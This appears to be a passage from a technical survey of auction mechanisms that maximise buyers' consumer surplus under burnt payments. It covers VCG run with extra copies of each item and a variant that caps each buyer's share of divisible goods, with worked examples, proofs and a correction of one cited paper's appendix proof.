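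The random part limits the welfare lost when buyers leave these offers unused. Suppose one buyer wants only one of ten items and values any of them at 2, while the other values every item at 1. If the seller gave nothing away beforehand, the first buyer would win the right to buy all ten items but buy only one. Welfare would be 2, when 11 was possible. Giving all ten away at random would achieve about 7 on average.

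Qiu also studies mechanisms in which honesty is a dominant strategy for every random draw, buyers never lose money and the seller never pays them. Qiu proves that these mechanisms need exponential communication to achieve an approximation ratio of 1.0001, even for two buyers whose valuations belong to a subclass of gross substitutes.

Posted prices avoid the limit that Dughmi and Vondrák prove by requiring each buyer to find their favourite bundle at those prices. For coverage valuations, no fast algorithm can always do this unless P = NP. Convex rounding needs only expected values, which are easy to calculate for an explicitly listed coverage valuation.

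## Running VCG with extra copies of each item

Ezra, Schoepflin and Shaulker aim for high consumer surplus instead of high welfare. Their mechanism runs VCG as if the seller had several copies of each item, which lowers the payments, and then holds a lottery for the items that really exist.

### Payments that benefit nobody

Some providers cannot or do not want to charge money. *Multidimensional Bayesian Utility Maximization* (Goldner and Lundy, 2024) describes health and social services that make people wait in line, fill out forms or try other medicines first. These ordeals work like prices, since only people who value the service highly put up with them. However, nobody gains the hours a patient spends in a queue, so the payment is burnt.

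Computer systems can burn payments too. *Optimal Mechanism Design and Money Burning* (Hartline and Roughgarden, 2008) gives the examples of a network that delays traffic and a mail system that accepts a message only after the sender's computer has done some work. The second is a form of proof-of-work, which researchers proposed as a defence against spam.

With burnt payments, consumer surplus is the only value anyone gets from the allocation, so the designer must decide how much of it to give up to learn who values the items most. Suppose two people want one item. A second-price auction leaves a surplus of $v_1-v_2$, where $v_1$ is the higher value, and a free lottery leaves $(v_1+v_2)/2$ on average. With values 10 and 9, the auction leaves 1 and the lottery 9.5. With values 10 and 1, the auction leaves 9 and the lottery 5.5. Hartline and Roughgarden point out that the lottery is better exactly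 when $v_1<3v_2$.

If the designer knows how values are distributed, the virtual values described earlier show which of the two to use. A buyer's expected payment equals the expected virtual value of what they win. Subtracting this from the expected value gives the buyer's expected utility:

$$\mathbf{E}[u]=\mathbf{E}\!\left[\frac{1-F(v)}{f(v)}\,x(v)\right].$$

The designer therefore wants to serve the buyers for whom $(1-F(v))/f(v)$ is largest. For values distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, this ratio is $1-v$, which is largest for buyers with low values. No truthful mechanism can favour them, because a buyer's chance of winning must not fall as their value rises. The designer's best option is a lottery that ignores the values. With two buyers, the lottery yields an average surplus of 1/2, compared with 1/3 for the auction. If very high values are more common, the auction can be better.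 When $F(v)=1-1/(1+v)^2$, the ratio is $(1+v)/2$, which rises with $v$. The auction then yields an average surplus of 4/3, compared with 1 for the lottery.

When the items differ, a lottery can also leave two winners each preferring what the other received. VCG avoids this, and Goldner and Lundy note that it charges nothing when everyone wants a different item. Its payments become large when several buyers want the same item.

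Some organisations avoid burning anything by handing out an artificial currency. Cai, Li and Wu (2026), in *Artificial Currency and Separate Selling*, mention business schools where students bid points for courses, and the charity Feeding America, which auctions truckloads of food to food banks for "shares". Participants lose nothing real by spending the currency, since it is worthless elsewhere. But their bids can only reveal which goods they prefer. With one item for sale, everyone who wants it would bid their whole allowance, whether it was worth 1 or 100 to them.

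VCG with copies uses burnt payments, and the seller doesn't need to know the distribution. Like Hartline and Roughgarden, it assumes the seller knows what an hour of waiting or a unit of computation costs each buyer. Suppose the seller thinks an hour's wait costs Ben \$20, but it really costs him \$10. The seller then converts a price of \$40 into a two-hour wait, which costs Ben only \$20. If the item is worth \$30 to Ben, he gains \$10 by bidding above \$40.

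### The mechanism

The seller fixes a whole number $r$ and a probability $q$ before seeing any reports. The mechanism then works as follows:

1. Draw $\ell$ uniformly at random from $0,1,\dots,r$.
2. Pretend that there are $2^\ell$ copies of every item.
3. For any set $S$ of copies, let $g(S)$ be the set of distinct items in it. From each report $v_i$, compute the transformed valuation $v_i'(S)=v_i(g(S))$, so that a second copy of the same item adds nothing.
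4. Run VCG on the transformed valuations. This gives buyer $i$ a set of copies $A_i'$ at a price $p_i'$. Take back any copy that adds no value for its holder.
5. With probability $q/2^\ell$, give buyer $i$ the real bundle $g(A_i')$ and charge $p_i'$. Otherwise, buyer $i$ receives nothing and pays nothing.

If the seller made the draws in step 5 independently for each buyer, two buyers might win the same item, so a rounding routine coordinates the draws.

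Suppose one item is for sale, four buyers value it at 10, 9, 4 and 1, and $r=2$. We can take $q=1$. The seller uses one, two or four copies, each with probability 1/3. With two copies, the buyers with values 10 and 9 each win a copy at a price of 4, and a coin flip decides which copy is real. With four copies, all four buyers win a copy for free.

| Copies | Values of the winners | Price | Each winner's chance | Expected welfare | Expected payment | Expected surplus |
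|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | 10, 9 | 4 | 1/2 | 9.5 | 4 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 10, 9, 4, 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The average surplus is $12.5/3\approx4.17$. Ordinary VCG, which is the first row, leaves only 1.

Extra copies reduce competition, so they lower the price, but they also give the item to buyers who value it less. The best number of copies depends on the buyers' values. If all four buyers valued the item at 10, one or two copies would leave no surplus and four would leave 10. If only one buyer wanted it, at 10, the surplus would be 10 with one copy, 5 with two and 2.5 with four. The seller doesn't know which case applies, so it chooses the number of copies at random.

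Using powers of two keeps the number of options small. Suppose there are 1,024 buyers, only one of whom wants the item. If the seller chose the number of copies uniformly at random from 1 to 1,024, this buyer would get the item with probability about 0.7%. Choosing uniformly among the eleven powers of two in that range would raise the probability to about 18%.

For a single item, this mechanism is the same as a lottery that Hartline and Roughgarden proposed in 2008. The lottery chooses a random power of two, $2^j$, picks a winner at random from the $2^j$ highest bidders, and charges the winner the highest bid outside that group.

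### Why honesty is optimal

For any fixed $\ell$, the mechanism passes the outcome-map test with $g$ as the outcome map. The transformed valuation of a set of copies is the buyer's true value for the real bundle that the seller may deliver, so an honest report maximises that bundle's value minus its price. The buyer's expected utility is this difference multiplied by $q/2^\ell$, a factor that no report can change. Honesty therefore maximises expected utility for every $\ell$, and would do so even if the seller announced $\ell$ before the bidding.

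The mechanism is also individually rational in every outcome, not just on average. An honest buyer who receives nothing pays nothing, and one who receives a bundle has utility $v_i'(A_i')-p_i'$, which is at least zero under VCG.

But buyers must not know the outcome of the rounding in advance. Suppose the seller in the example uses two copies, gives the first to the highest bidder and the second to the next-highest, and has already decided that the first is real. If the buyer with value 9 knows this, they can bid 11, win the item at a price of 4 and gain 5. For a single item, the seller can prevent this by ordering all the buyers randomly beforehand and giving the item to the first winner in that order. A buyer's bid then decides only whether they are among the winners, and the mechanism is universally truthful. For several items, Ezra and colleagues prove only truthfulness in expectation.

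For each $\ell$, the mechanism is maximal-in-distributional-range. Every allocation $X'$ of the copies corresponds to a lottery over real allocations, in which buyer $i$ receives $g(X_i')$ with probability $q/2^\ell$. These lotteries form a range that does not depend on the reports. The expected welfare of each is

$$\frac{q}{2^\ell}\sum_i v_i'(X_i'),$$

so maximising it over the range is the same as maximising welfare with copies. The expected externality payments are $q/2^\ell$ times the payments from VCG on the copies, which is what the buyers pay on average.

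The number $2^\ell/q$ plays the role of $\alpha$ in the Lavi-Swamy construction, where the seller also scales every buyer's chance by the same fixed factor. That construction scales the chances to make a fractional allocation feasible. Here the scaling also limits how much any one buyer can take, because a buyer can use at most one copy of an item and so never has more than a $1/2^\ell$ chance of getting it. If the goods are divisible, the seller can cap each buyer's share directly and needs no copies.

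### Rounding for unit-demand buyers

If every buyer wants only one item, the seller can use $q=1$. The seller picks one of each item's $2^\ell$ copies at random and declares it real. Whoever holds that copy receives the item and pays their price. If nobody holds it, the item stays unsold.

Each buyer holds at most one copy after step 4, so each has a chance of exactly $1/2^\ell$. Only one copy of each item is real, so the seller never promises the same item twice.

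For example, suppose four buyers each want one of two items:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer 1 | 10 | 6 |
| Buyer 2 | 9 | 3 |
| Buyer 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Buyer 4 | 2 | 6 |

With one copy of each item, VCG gives A to buyer 1 for 9 and B to buyer 4 for 5, which leaves a surplus of 2. With two copies of each, buyers 1 and 2 get the copies of A, and buyers 3 and 4 get the copies of B. If buyer 1 or buyer 2 were absent, buyer 3 would get A instead of B, which would raise the others' total value by 3. Each copy of A therefore costs 3, and the copies of B are free.

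The seller flips one coin to choose whether buyer 1 or buyer 2 gets A and pays 3, and another to choose whether buyer 3 or buyer 4 gets B. The expected surplus is $(7+6+5+6)/2=12$. With four copies of each item, every buyer wins a copy of their favourite for free but has only a 1/4 chance of receiving the actual item, and the expected surplus is 8.25.

### Rounding for identical items

Suppose the seller has $m$ identical items and each buyer's valuation is submodular, so each extra unit is worth no more than the one before. If the seller picked a real copy of each unit separately, a buyer who won two units might receive only one of them. Ezra and colleagues keep each buyer's bundle whole, but to do so they use $q=1/2$.

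The seller places the copies in a line, one complete set of $m$ units after another, and gives each buyer a consecutive stretch. No buyer has a use for more than $m$ units, so each stretch either lies within one set or crosses the boundary between two neighbouring sets. It never contains two copies of the same unit. The seller then picks one of the $2^\ell$ sets at random and flips a coin:

- On heads, it serves every buyer whose stretch lies entirely within that set. Together they need at most $m$ units.
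- On tails, it serves the buyer whose stretch begins in that set and ends in the next, if there is one. This buyer also needs at most $m$ units.

Either way, a buyer is served for exactly one combination of set and coin, which has probability $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac1{2^\ell}$.

Suppose there are four real units and two sets of copies, and VCG gives three buyers 3, 3 and 2 of the eight units. If the units are assigned in order, the first buyer gets units 1 to 3, the second gets 4 to 6, and the third gets 7 and 8. The first set ends after unit 4, so only the second buyer has units from both sets.

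| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First set | First buyer | Second buyer |
| Second set | Third buyer | Nobody |

Each buyer has a 1/4 chance of winning. A quarter of the time nobody gets anything, although the seller has four units. Giving the units to the third buyer at those times would raise that buyer's chance to 1/2. But whether there is an outcome where nobody gets anything depends on the buyers' reports, so buyers could then try to influence their chances by lying.

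### Bounding the payments

We still need to show that the payments don't consume too much of the welfare. Let $\mathrm{SW}(k)$ be the greatest possible welfare with $k$ copies of each item, and let $P(k)$ be the total VCG payment in that case. If the buyers have gross substitutes valuations, then

$$P(2k)\ \le\ 2\big(\mathrm{SW}(2k)-\mathrm{SW}(k)\big).$$

So if the total payments remain high after the seller doubles the supply, doubling must have raised welfare by at least half of those payments. In the example with values 10, 9, 4 and 1, going from one copy to two raises welfare by 9, and the payments with two copies total 8.

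The proof relies on welfare being submodular in the supply, meaning that extra copies add less welfare when the seller already has more items. This holds because a gross substitutes valuation stays gross substitutes when items are copied, and because the maximum welfare of gross substitutes buyers is itself a gross substitutes function of the set of items available.

1. Let $A_i$ be buyer $i$'s bundle when there are $2k$ copies of each item. Suppose the seller received another copy of everything in $A_i$. It could give these new copies to buyer $i$ and divide the original supply among the others as if buyer $i$ were absent. Welfare would then rise by exactly buyer $i$'s payment. The best allocation of the larger supply is at least as good, so
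$$p_i\le \mathrm{SW}(2k\text{ copies}+A_i)-\mathrm{SW}(2k).$$
2. Let $d_j$ be the welfare gain from adding one copy of item $j$ alone to the $2k$ copies of everything. By submodularity, adding all of $A_i$ gains at most the sum of $d_j$ over the items in $A_i$.
3. Add up these bounds for all buyers. Together they hold at most $2k$ copies of item $j$, so $P(2k)\le 2k\sum_j d_j$.
4. Now go from $k$ copies to $2k$ by adding the new ones one at a time. The supply is smaller than in step 2, so each new copy of $j$ gains at least $d_j$. Therefore $\mathrm{SW}(2k)-\mathrm{SW}(k)\ge k\sum_j d_j$, which is at least half of $P(2k)$.

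Steps 2 and 4 fail for some submodular valuations. In the earlier example, three items are worth 2, 2 and 4 to a buyer whose total value is capped at 4. We can add a second buyer who wants only the third item and values it at 3. If the seller has only the third item, the best welfare is 4. Adding either of the other items raises it to 5, because the second buyer can then take the third item. Adding both raises it to 7, a gain of 3, although each item alone adds only 1.

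### The main lemma

For gross substitutes valuations, the expected consumer surplus is at least

$$\frac{q}{r+1}\left(\mathrm{SW}(1)-\frac{\mathrm{SW}(2^r)}{2^r}\right).$$

To prove this, let $w_\ell=\mathrm{SW}(2^\ell)/2^\ell$, the welfare per copy. If the seller draws $\ell$, each buyer receives their bundle with probability $q/2^\ell$, so the expected surplus is $q/2^\ell$ times $\mathrm{SW}(2^\ell)-P(2^\ell)$. For $\ell\ge1$, the bound on the payments gives

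$$\frac{\mathrm{SW}(2^\ell)-P(2^\ell)}{2^\ell}\ \ge\ \frac{2\,\mathrm{SW}(2^{\ell-1})-\mathrm{SW}(2^\ell)}{2^\ell}\ =\ w_{\ell-1}-w_\ell.$$

The surplus is therefore at least $q$ times the fall in welfare per copy since the last doubling. For $\ell=0$, it is at least zero, because VCG never charges buyers more than their bundles are worth. When we add the bounds for all $\ell$, the intermediate terms cancel and leave $q(w_0-w_r)$. Each $\ell$ has probability $1/(r+1)$, which gives the lemma.

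In the four-buyer example, $w_0=10$, $w_1=9.5$ and $w_2=6$. The proof guarantees a surplus of 0 with one copy, 0.5 with two and 3.5 with four, for an average of about 1.33. The true average is 4.17, more than three times as high, partly because the bound does not use the fact that four buyers pay nothing when there are four copies of each item.

### The logarithmic ratio

To turn the lemma into an approximation ratio, we need $\mathrm{SW}(2^r)/2^r$ to be small compared with $\mathrm{SW}(1)$. However many copies there are, no buyer gets more value than from one copy of everything. The seller could give that set to a single buyer even with no extra copies, so it is worth at most $\mathrm{SW}(1)$ to each of them. With $n$ buyers, $\mathrm{SW}(2^r)$ is therefore at most $n\,\mathrm{SW}(1)$, and the ratio of the best welfare to the expected surplus is at most

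$$\frac{r+1}{q\,(1-n/2^r)}.$$

Ezra and colleagues choose $r=2\log_2 n$, so $n/2^r$ equals $1/n$ and the ratio is of order $\log n$. For 1,024 unit-demand buyers, $r$ is 20 and the bound is about 21. Setting $r=13$ would lower the bound to 16. For identical items, both bounds double because $q=1/2$.

A large $r$ protects against bad cases but wastes items in others. With four buyers, $r=2\log_2 n$ is 4, so the seller may also use eight or sixteen copies. For the values 10, 9, 4 and 1, these yield surpluses of 3 and 1.5, because the real copy often belongs to nobody. Adding these two options, for five in total, lowers the average surplus from 4.17 to 3.4.

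In general, no mechanism can achieve a ratio better than order $\log n$. For unit-demand buyers with different items, the best earlier ratio was much higher. *Efficient Money Burning in General Domains* (Fotakis, Tsipras and colleagues, 2016) gives a mechanism whose ratio grows with the logarithm of the number of possible outcomes. Goldner and Lundy calculate that this is of order $m\log n$ for $n$ unit-demand buyers and $m$ items. With ten items and 1,000 buyers, that is about 100, compared with about 10 for $\log n$, ignoring constant factors.

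### When buyers have different favourites

The worst case for consumer surplus is when every buyer wants the same item. If buyers' tastes are spread out, fewer copies are enough. Ezra and colleagues study unit-demand buyers with independent random valuations and assume each of the $m$ items is equally likely to be a given buyer's favourite. Buyers may have different distributions, and one buyer's values for different items may be related.

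With enough copies, every buyer would get their favourite item. Let $T$ be the expected total value of these favourites, so the expected value of $\mathrm{SW}(2^r)$ is at most $T$. To compare $T$ with the best welfare without copies, suppose the seller gives each item to a random buyer among those who like it best. A given buyer has a $1/m$ chance of sharing a favourite with each of the other $n-1$ buyers, so the buyer receives their favourite with probability

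$$\frac mn\left(1-\Big(1-\frac1m\Big)^n\right).$$

This probability is 3/4 for two buyers and two items, and at least $(1-1/e)\min\{1,m/n\}$ in general. It depends only on the other buyers' tastes, so it is unaffected by how much the buyer values the item. The expected value of $\mathrm{SW}(1)$ is therefore at least $(1-1/e)\min\{1,m/n\}\,T$.

Now choose the smallest $r$ for which

$$2^r\ \ge\ \frac{2e}{e-1}\max\Big\{1,\frac nm\Big\}.$$

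The term subtracted in the lemma is then at most half the expected welfare, so the ratio is at most $2(r+1)$, which is of order $\max\{1,\log(n/m)\}$. If there are at least as many items as buyers, $r=2$ and the ratio is at most 6. With 1,000 buyers and 500 items, $r=3$ and the ratio is at most 8.

Only this guarantee depends on the assumption about favourites, so if the assumption is false, honesty is still optimal, but the surplus may be lower. The guarantee weakens gradually as favourites become more concentrated. Goldner and Lundy report that if each item is a buyer's favourite with probability at most $c/m$, the ratio is of order $1+\log(cn/m)$. Favourites are evenly spread when $c=1$, but when $c=m$ all the buyers may have the same favourite, and the ratio returns to the order of $\log n$.

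Goldner and Lundy consider VCG with copies less practical and far more complex than their own mechanism. In theirs, each buyer names a favourite item, and the seller allocates each item separately among the buyers who named it. When there are more buyers than items, the seller allocates each item by Hartline and Roughgarden's lottery. If all values are independent and come from the same distribution, their mechanism also achieves a ratio of order $1+\log(n/m)$.

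But naming one's true favourite is optimal only on average over the other buyers' values. Suppose a buyer values A at 10 and B at 9. If ten others have named A and nobody has named B, the buyer should name B and get it for free. In VCG with copies, honesty is optimal whatever the others report, because the mechanism decides which item each buyer competes for.

### Where the mechanism breaks down

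**The seller chooses the number of copies after seeing the reports.** This can give a buyer a reason to lie. Suppose the seller in the four-buyer example picks whichever of one, two or four copies yields the most surplus according to the reports. If everyone is honest, the seller uses four copies, and the buyer with value 10 has a 1/4 chance of getting the item for free, for an expected utility of 2.5. If that buyer reports 15 instead, the calculated surpluses for one, two and four copies are 6, 8 and 7.25, so the seller uses two. The buyer then has a 1/2 chance of getting the item at a price of 4, for an expected utility of 3.

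**Buyers keep redundant copies.** Suppose A and B each have two copies, one of which is real. Buyer 1 wants one item and values A at 10 and B at 9, while buyer 2 wants only A. If both are honest, each wins a copy of A for free, so buyer 1 has a 1/2 chance of getting the real one and an expected utility of 5. Now suppose the seller gives each unclaimed copy to a buyer who already holds a copy of the same item. Buyer 1 can then claim to want only B, receive both copies, and be certain to get the real one, which is worth 9. If the seller instead takes back the second copy, the same lie gives buyer 1 only a 1/2 chance of getting B, for an expected utility of 4.5.

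**The seller cannot round the allocation.** The main lemma applies to all gross substitutes valuations if the seller can serve every buyer with probability $q/2^\ell$. Ezra and colleagues give no routine for serving buyers this way across the whole class. Suppose the three buyers from the earlier example, who want overlapping pairs of the items A, B and C, have additive valuations. With two copies of each item, all three win their pairs, but the seller can deliver only one whole pair at a time. The seller therefore cannot give all three buyers a chance above 1/3, which rules out any $q$ above 2/3.

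No fixed $q$ above zero works for every sale of this kind. For example, 57 items can be arranged into 57 bundles of eight so that every item is in eight bundles and any two bundles share an item. If 57 additive buyers each want a different bundle, eight copies of each item are enough to satisfy them all. But the seller can still deliver only one whole bundle at a time, so $q$ is at most $8/57\approx0.14$. Larger arrangements of the same type lower this bound further.

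For additive buyers, the seller can avoid the problem by splitting the bundles. It picks one copy of each item at random and gives the item to the buyer who holds that copy, or to nobody if the copy is unclaimed. Each buyer gets each item in their bundle with probability $1/2^\ell$, so on average they receive exactly that fraction of the bundle's value. Ezra and colleagues extend this method to some buyers who can use only certain combinations of items, such as any three. VCG gives these buyers only combinations they can use in full, so their values still add up.

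For this to work, the seller must know which combinations each buyer can use. Suppose a buyer values A and B at 4 each but can use only one of them, and nobody else wants either. With two copies of each, an honest buyer wins a copy of one item and has a 1/2 chance of getting it, for an expected utility of 2. If the buyer claims to be able to use both, they win a copy of each and have a 3/4 chance of getting at least one item, which raises their expected utility to 3.

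Ezra and colleagues leave open whether some version of the method works for submodular, XOS or subadditive valuations in general. Goldner, Lundy and Tsilivis (2026) report in *A Constant-Factor Approximation to Multidimensional Consumer Utility* that Ezra has since achieved a logarithmic ratio for arbitrary valuations.

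## Capping how much of a divisible good each buyer can use

VCG with copies ends in a lottery because the seller cannot give half an item to each of two buyers. *Multi-Parameter Mechanisms for Consumer Surplus Maximization* (Ezra, Schoepflin and Shaulker, 2024), a later version of the paper on copies, considers goods that can be divided this way, such as processor time or water. Its restricted capacity VCG limits the fraction of each good that any one buyer can use. This lowers the payments because, if a buyer stayed away, the others could use less of that buyer's share.

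### The mechanism

The seller has one unit of each of $m$ goods. A buyer's bundle is now a list of fractions $x=(x_1,\dots,x_m)$, one for each good, and the buyers' fractions of each good add up to at most 1. Valuations are concave, as in the classical model of resource allocation described in *A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms* (2026), so the average of two bundles is worth at least the average of their values. With a single good, this means each extra bit adds no more value than the one before. As before, the empty bundle is worth 0, and more of a good never makes a bundle worth less.

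The seller fixes a whole number $r$ before seeing any reports. The mechanism then works as follows:

1. Draw $\ell$ uniformly at random from $0,1,\dots,r$ and set the cap $q=2^{-\ell}$.
2. From each report $v_i$, compute $v_i^q(x)=v_i(\min(q,x))$, taking the minimum for each good separately. With a cap of 1/2, for example, the bundle $(0.8,\,0.3)$ counts as $(0.5,\,0.3)$.
3. Run VCG on the capped valuations. If the chosen allocation gives a buyer more than $q$ of some good, withhold the excess.

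Any fixed cap $q$ passes the outcome-map test with $h(x)=\min(q,x)$. The seller can always deliver $h(x)$ to all the buyers at once, because nobody receives more than in the original allocation. The mechanism is therefore the same as VCG over a fixed range, namely the allocations that give no buyer more than $q$ of any good. Capping doesn't change the value of these allocations, and it gives any other allocation the same value as the one in the range obtained by reducing every amount above $q$ to $q$.

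Each draw of $\ell$ thus gives a deterministic mechanism that is truthful and individually rational, so the whole mechanism is universally truthful, unlike VCG with copies of several different items.

The seller has to withhold whatever is left once every buyer has reached the cap. If three buyers each take a quarter of a good under a cap of 1/4, the last quarter stays unsold. If the seller gave it to the highest bidder for free, every buyer would have a reason to exaggerate how much they value the good.

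### Two buyers with square-root valuations

Suppose one good is for sale, and a share $x$ is worth $4\sqrt x$ to the first buyer and $3\sqrt x$ to the second. Without a cap, welfare is greatest when the first buyer gets 0.64 and the second gets 0.36, because the next bit of the good is then worth the same to both. If each buyer can use at most 1/2, each gets half.

| | Share | Value | Payment | Utility |
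|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer 1, no cap | 0.64 | 3.2 | $3-1.8=1.2$ | 2 |
| Buyer 2, no cap | 0.36 | 1.8 | $4-3.2=0.8$ | 1 |
| Buyer 1, cap of 1/2 | 0.5 | 2.83 | 0 | 2.83 |
| Buyer 2, cap of 1/2 | 0.5 | 2.12 | 0 | 2.12 |

The cap lowers welfare from 5 to about 4.95 but removes payments of 2, so consumer surplus rises from 3 to about 4.95. Neither buyer pays, because neither could use more than half of the good even if the other stayed away.

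The seller must apply the cap to both parts of the payment formula. If the seller capped the shares but calculated, without a cap, what each buyer would get alone, buyer 1 would pay $3-2.12=0.88$ and buyer 2 would pay $4-2.83=1.17$. Buyers would still do best by being honest, but the surplus would be only about 2.90, less than with no cap.

Limiting each buyer's share makes buyers compete less, whereas limiting the total supply makes them compete harder. Ezra and colleagues contrast their approach with earlier mechanisms by Roughgarden, Talgam-Cohen and Yan, which restrict supply to raise revenue.

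### Shares instead of lottery tickets

In the earlier example with copies, four buyers valued one item at 10, 9, 4 and 1. Suppose the item is divisible, and a buyer who gets a fraction of it gets the same fraction of its value. With $r=2$, the first buyer gets everything under a cap of 1, the first two get half each under a cap of 1/2, and all four get a quarter each under a cap of 1/4. Welfare and payments under these caps equal the expected amounts with one, two and four copies, respectively, so the average surplus is again about 4.17. Under a cap of 1/2, the buyer with value 9 always receives half the good and pays 2, the value of that half to the third buyer, instead of having a 1/2 chance of receiving the whole item at a price of 4, as with two copies.

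### Bounding the payments

Let $\mathrm{SW}(q)$ be the greatest possible welfare when no buyer can use more than $q$ of any good, and let $P(q)$ be the total VCG payment with that cap. If valuations are concave, then for every $q\le 1/2$,

$$P(q)\ \le\ 2\,\mathrm{SW}(q)-\mathrm{SW}(2q).$$

The first thing to check is that capping a concave valuation leaves it concave. For two bundles $x$ and $y$ and any $t$ between 0 and 1,

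$$t\min(q,x)+(1-t)\min(q,y)\ \le\ \min\big(q,\;tx+(1-t)y\big),$$

because the left side is no greater than $q$ and no greater than $tx+(1-t)y$. The right side is therefore worth at least as much to the buyer as the left, and by the concavity of the original valuation, the left is worth at least the weighted average of the two capped bundles' values.

Now keep $q$ fixed and let $W(s)$ be the greatest welfare under this cap when the seller has the amounts $s=(s_1,\dots,s_m)$ of the goods. $W$ is also concave, because averaging the best allocations for two supplies gives a possible allocation of the average supply, and its welfare is at least the average of the two maximum welfares.

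A concave curve never rises above its tangent. The same holds with several goods, so there are prices $g_1,\dots,g_m$, none of them negative, such that for every supply $s$,

$$W(s)\ \le\ W(1,\dots,1)+\sum_j g_j\,(s_j-1).$$

The rest of the proof uses these prices:

1. Let $A_i$ be buyer $i$'s bundle. As in the proof for copies, buyer $i$'s payment is at most the increase in $W$ when the supply grows by a second helping of $A_i$. By the price inequality, this is at most the cost of $A_i$ at the prices $g_j$.
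2. Add this up over the buyers. Together they receive at most one unit of each good, so $P(q)\le\sum_j g_j$.
3. Apply the price inequality to half the supply. This gives $\sum_j g_j\le 2\big(W(1,\dots,1)-W(\tfrac12,\dots,\tfrac12)\big)$.
4. Take the best allocation with a cap of $2q$ and halve every share. Nobody now has more than $q$ of any good, and the allocation needs only half the supply. By concavity, each buyer keeps at least half of their value, so $W(\tfrac12,\dots,\tfrac12)\ge\tfrac12\mathrm{SW}(2q)$. Since $W(1,\dots,1)$ is $\mathrm{SW}(q)$, the bound follows.

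We can check the first two steps with the square-root buyers and no cap. Their maximum welfare from a supply $s$ is $5\sqrt s$, so the price, which is the slope at $s=1$, is 2.5. At this price, their shares would cost 1.6 and 0.9, but they pay only 1.2 and 0.8.

The appendix proof in Ezra and colleagues' paper also begins with step 1, but its last step is wrong. It takes the shares buyers would get from half the supply, adds each separately to the full supply, and totals the welfare gains. It then assumes this total is at least half of what the shares from the full supply would give.

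Suppose the cap is 1/2. Buyer 1 values the good at 10 per unit, buyers 2 and 3 value it at 8 per unit up to a quarter of a unit, and buyer 4 values it at 4 per unit up to a quarter. From the full supply, the first three buyers get 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. From half the supply, buyer 1 gets everything. Once the full supply is allocated, only buyer 4 can use more, so adding any one of these shares to the full supply raises the total value by 1. The gains total 1 for the single share from half the supply and 3 for the three shares from the full supply, and 1 is less than half of 3. The bound still holds here, since the payments total 3 and the bound is $2\times9-10=8$.

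### Goods that buyers need together

The proof for copies needed gross substitutes valuations to split the gain from a bundle into gains from single items. Here the prices $g_j$ provide the split, and they exist for all concave valuations, including some with complements.

For example, suppose a computing job needs equal amounts of processor time and memory. Its owner values fractions $x_1$ of the processor and $x_2$ of the memory at $8\min(x_1,x_2)$, which is concave. A second buyer wants only processor time and values the whole processor at 6. Without a cap, the first buyer gets everything, pays 6 and keeps a surplus of 2. With a cap of 1/2, the first buyer gets half of both goods, worth 4, and the second gets the other half of the processor, worth 3. Nobody pays, so the buyers' total surplus is 7. Half of the memory goes unused because the first buyer has reached the cap and the second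 has no use for memory.

### The logarithmic ratio

Let $r$ be $\log_2 n$, rounded up to a whole number, and suppose there are at least two buyers. We can bound the surplus for each cap that the seller may draw:

- With no cap ($q=1$), the surplus is at least zero, as it was with one copy.
- With a cap between the largest and the smallest, the payment bound gives $\mathrm{SW}(q)-P(q)\ge\mathrm{SW}(2q)-\mathrm{SW}(q)$. The surplus is at least the welfare lost in the last halving of the cap.
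- With the smallest cap, $q=2^{-r}$, which is at most $1/n$, all buyers can have as much as they can use without taking anything from each other. Nobody pays, so the surplus is the whole of $\mathrm{SW}(2^{-r})$.

When we add these up, the intermediate terms cancel, and the total is at least

$$\mathrm{SW}(1)-\mathrm{SW}(2^{1-r})+\mathrm{SW}(2^{-r})\ \ge\ \tfrac12\,\mathrm{SW}(1).$$

The last inequality holds because halving the cap loses at most half the welfare, since the seller can always halve everyone's shares. The seller draws each cap with probability $1/(r+1)$, so the expected surplus is at least $\mathrm{SW}(1)/(2(r+1))$ and the approximation ratio is at most $2(r+1)$. This ratio is of order $\log n$, and a lower bound by Hartline and Roughgarden shows that this order is the best possible.

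For 1,024 buyers, the bound is 22. If they all have the same linear valuation of one good, the actual ratio is 11, because competition eliminates the surplus under every cap except the smallest. The proof doesn't use the uncapped draw, so a seller could leave it out and lower the bound to 20. In the example with four buyers, the proof guarantees surpluses of 0, 0.5 and 6 for the three caps, which average about 2.17, while the actual average is 4.17.

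The general mechanism by Fotakis and colleagues is of little use here, because its ratio grows with the number of outcomes, and a divisible good can be split in infinitely many ways.

### Valuations that are not concave

The surplus guarantee depends on concavity, but truthfulness doesn't, because VCG over a fixed range of allocations is truthful for any valuations. Suppose two buyers each value the whole good at 10 and any smaller share at 0. Without a cap, one of them gets the good and pays 10. With a cap of 1/2, neither gets anything useful. The surplus is zero in both cases, although giving the good for free to one of them at random would leave a surplus of 10.

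Both uses of concavity fail in this example. Halving the shares eliminates all of the welfare instead of at most half, and the payment bound for a cap of 1/2 becomes $2\times0-10=-10$, while the payments are 0. The ratio can also be large in less extreme cases. It is 4 if a share $x$ is worth $10x^2$ to each buyer, and 1,024 if it is worth $10x^{10}$.

Ezra's later mechanism for arbitrary valuations can handle such buyers. According to Goldner and colleagues, its ratio is $1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1n$ if the number of outcomes is finite. A seller could meet this condition by dividing the good into hundredths.

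### Choosing the cap after seeing the reports

With linear buyers, the best cap depends on how far apart their values are, so a seller may want to choose the cap after seeing the reports. Suppose two buyers value the whole good at 10 and 4. The surplus after payments is $5+2=7$ with a cap of 1/2 and $10-4=6$ with no cap. If both buyers report honestly, a seller who picks the option with the larger surplus imposes the cap, and the first buyer gets half the good for free, for a utility of 5.

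If the first buyer reports 13 instead, the calculated surplus is 8.5 with the cap and 9 without it, so the seller lifts the cap and the first buyer gets the whole good for 4. The lie raises that buyer's utility from 5 to 6 and lowers the total surplus from 7 to 6. The seller lifts the cap only if one buyer's reported value is more than three times the other's, but that buyer benefits from lifting it whenever their true value is more than twice the other's. A buyer whose value is between two and three times the other's can therefore gain by exaggerating it.

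The seller must also be able to tell the buyers apart. Even if the cap is fixed at 1/2, the first buyer can enter the sale under two names and report 10 under each. The buyer then gets half the good under each name and pays 2 for each half, so they again get the whole good for 4.

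## How good the consumer surplus guarantees are

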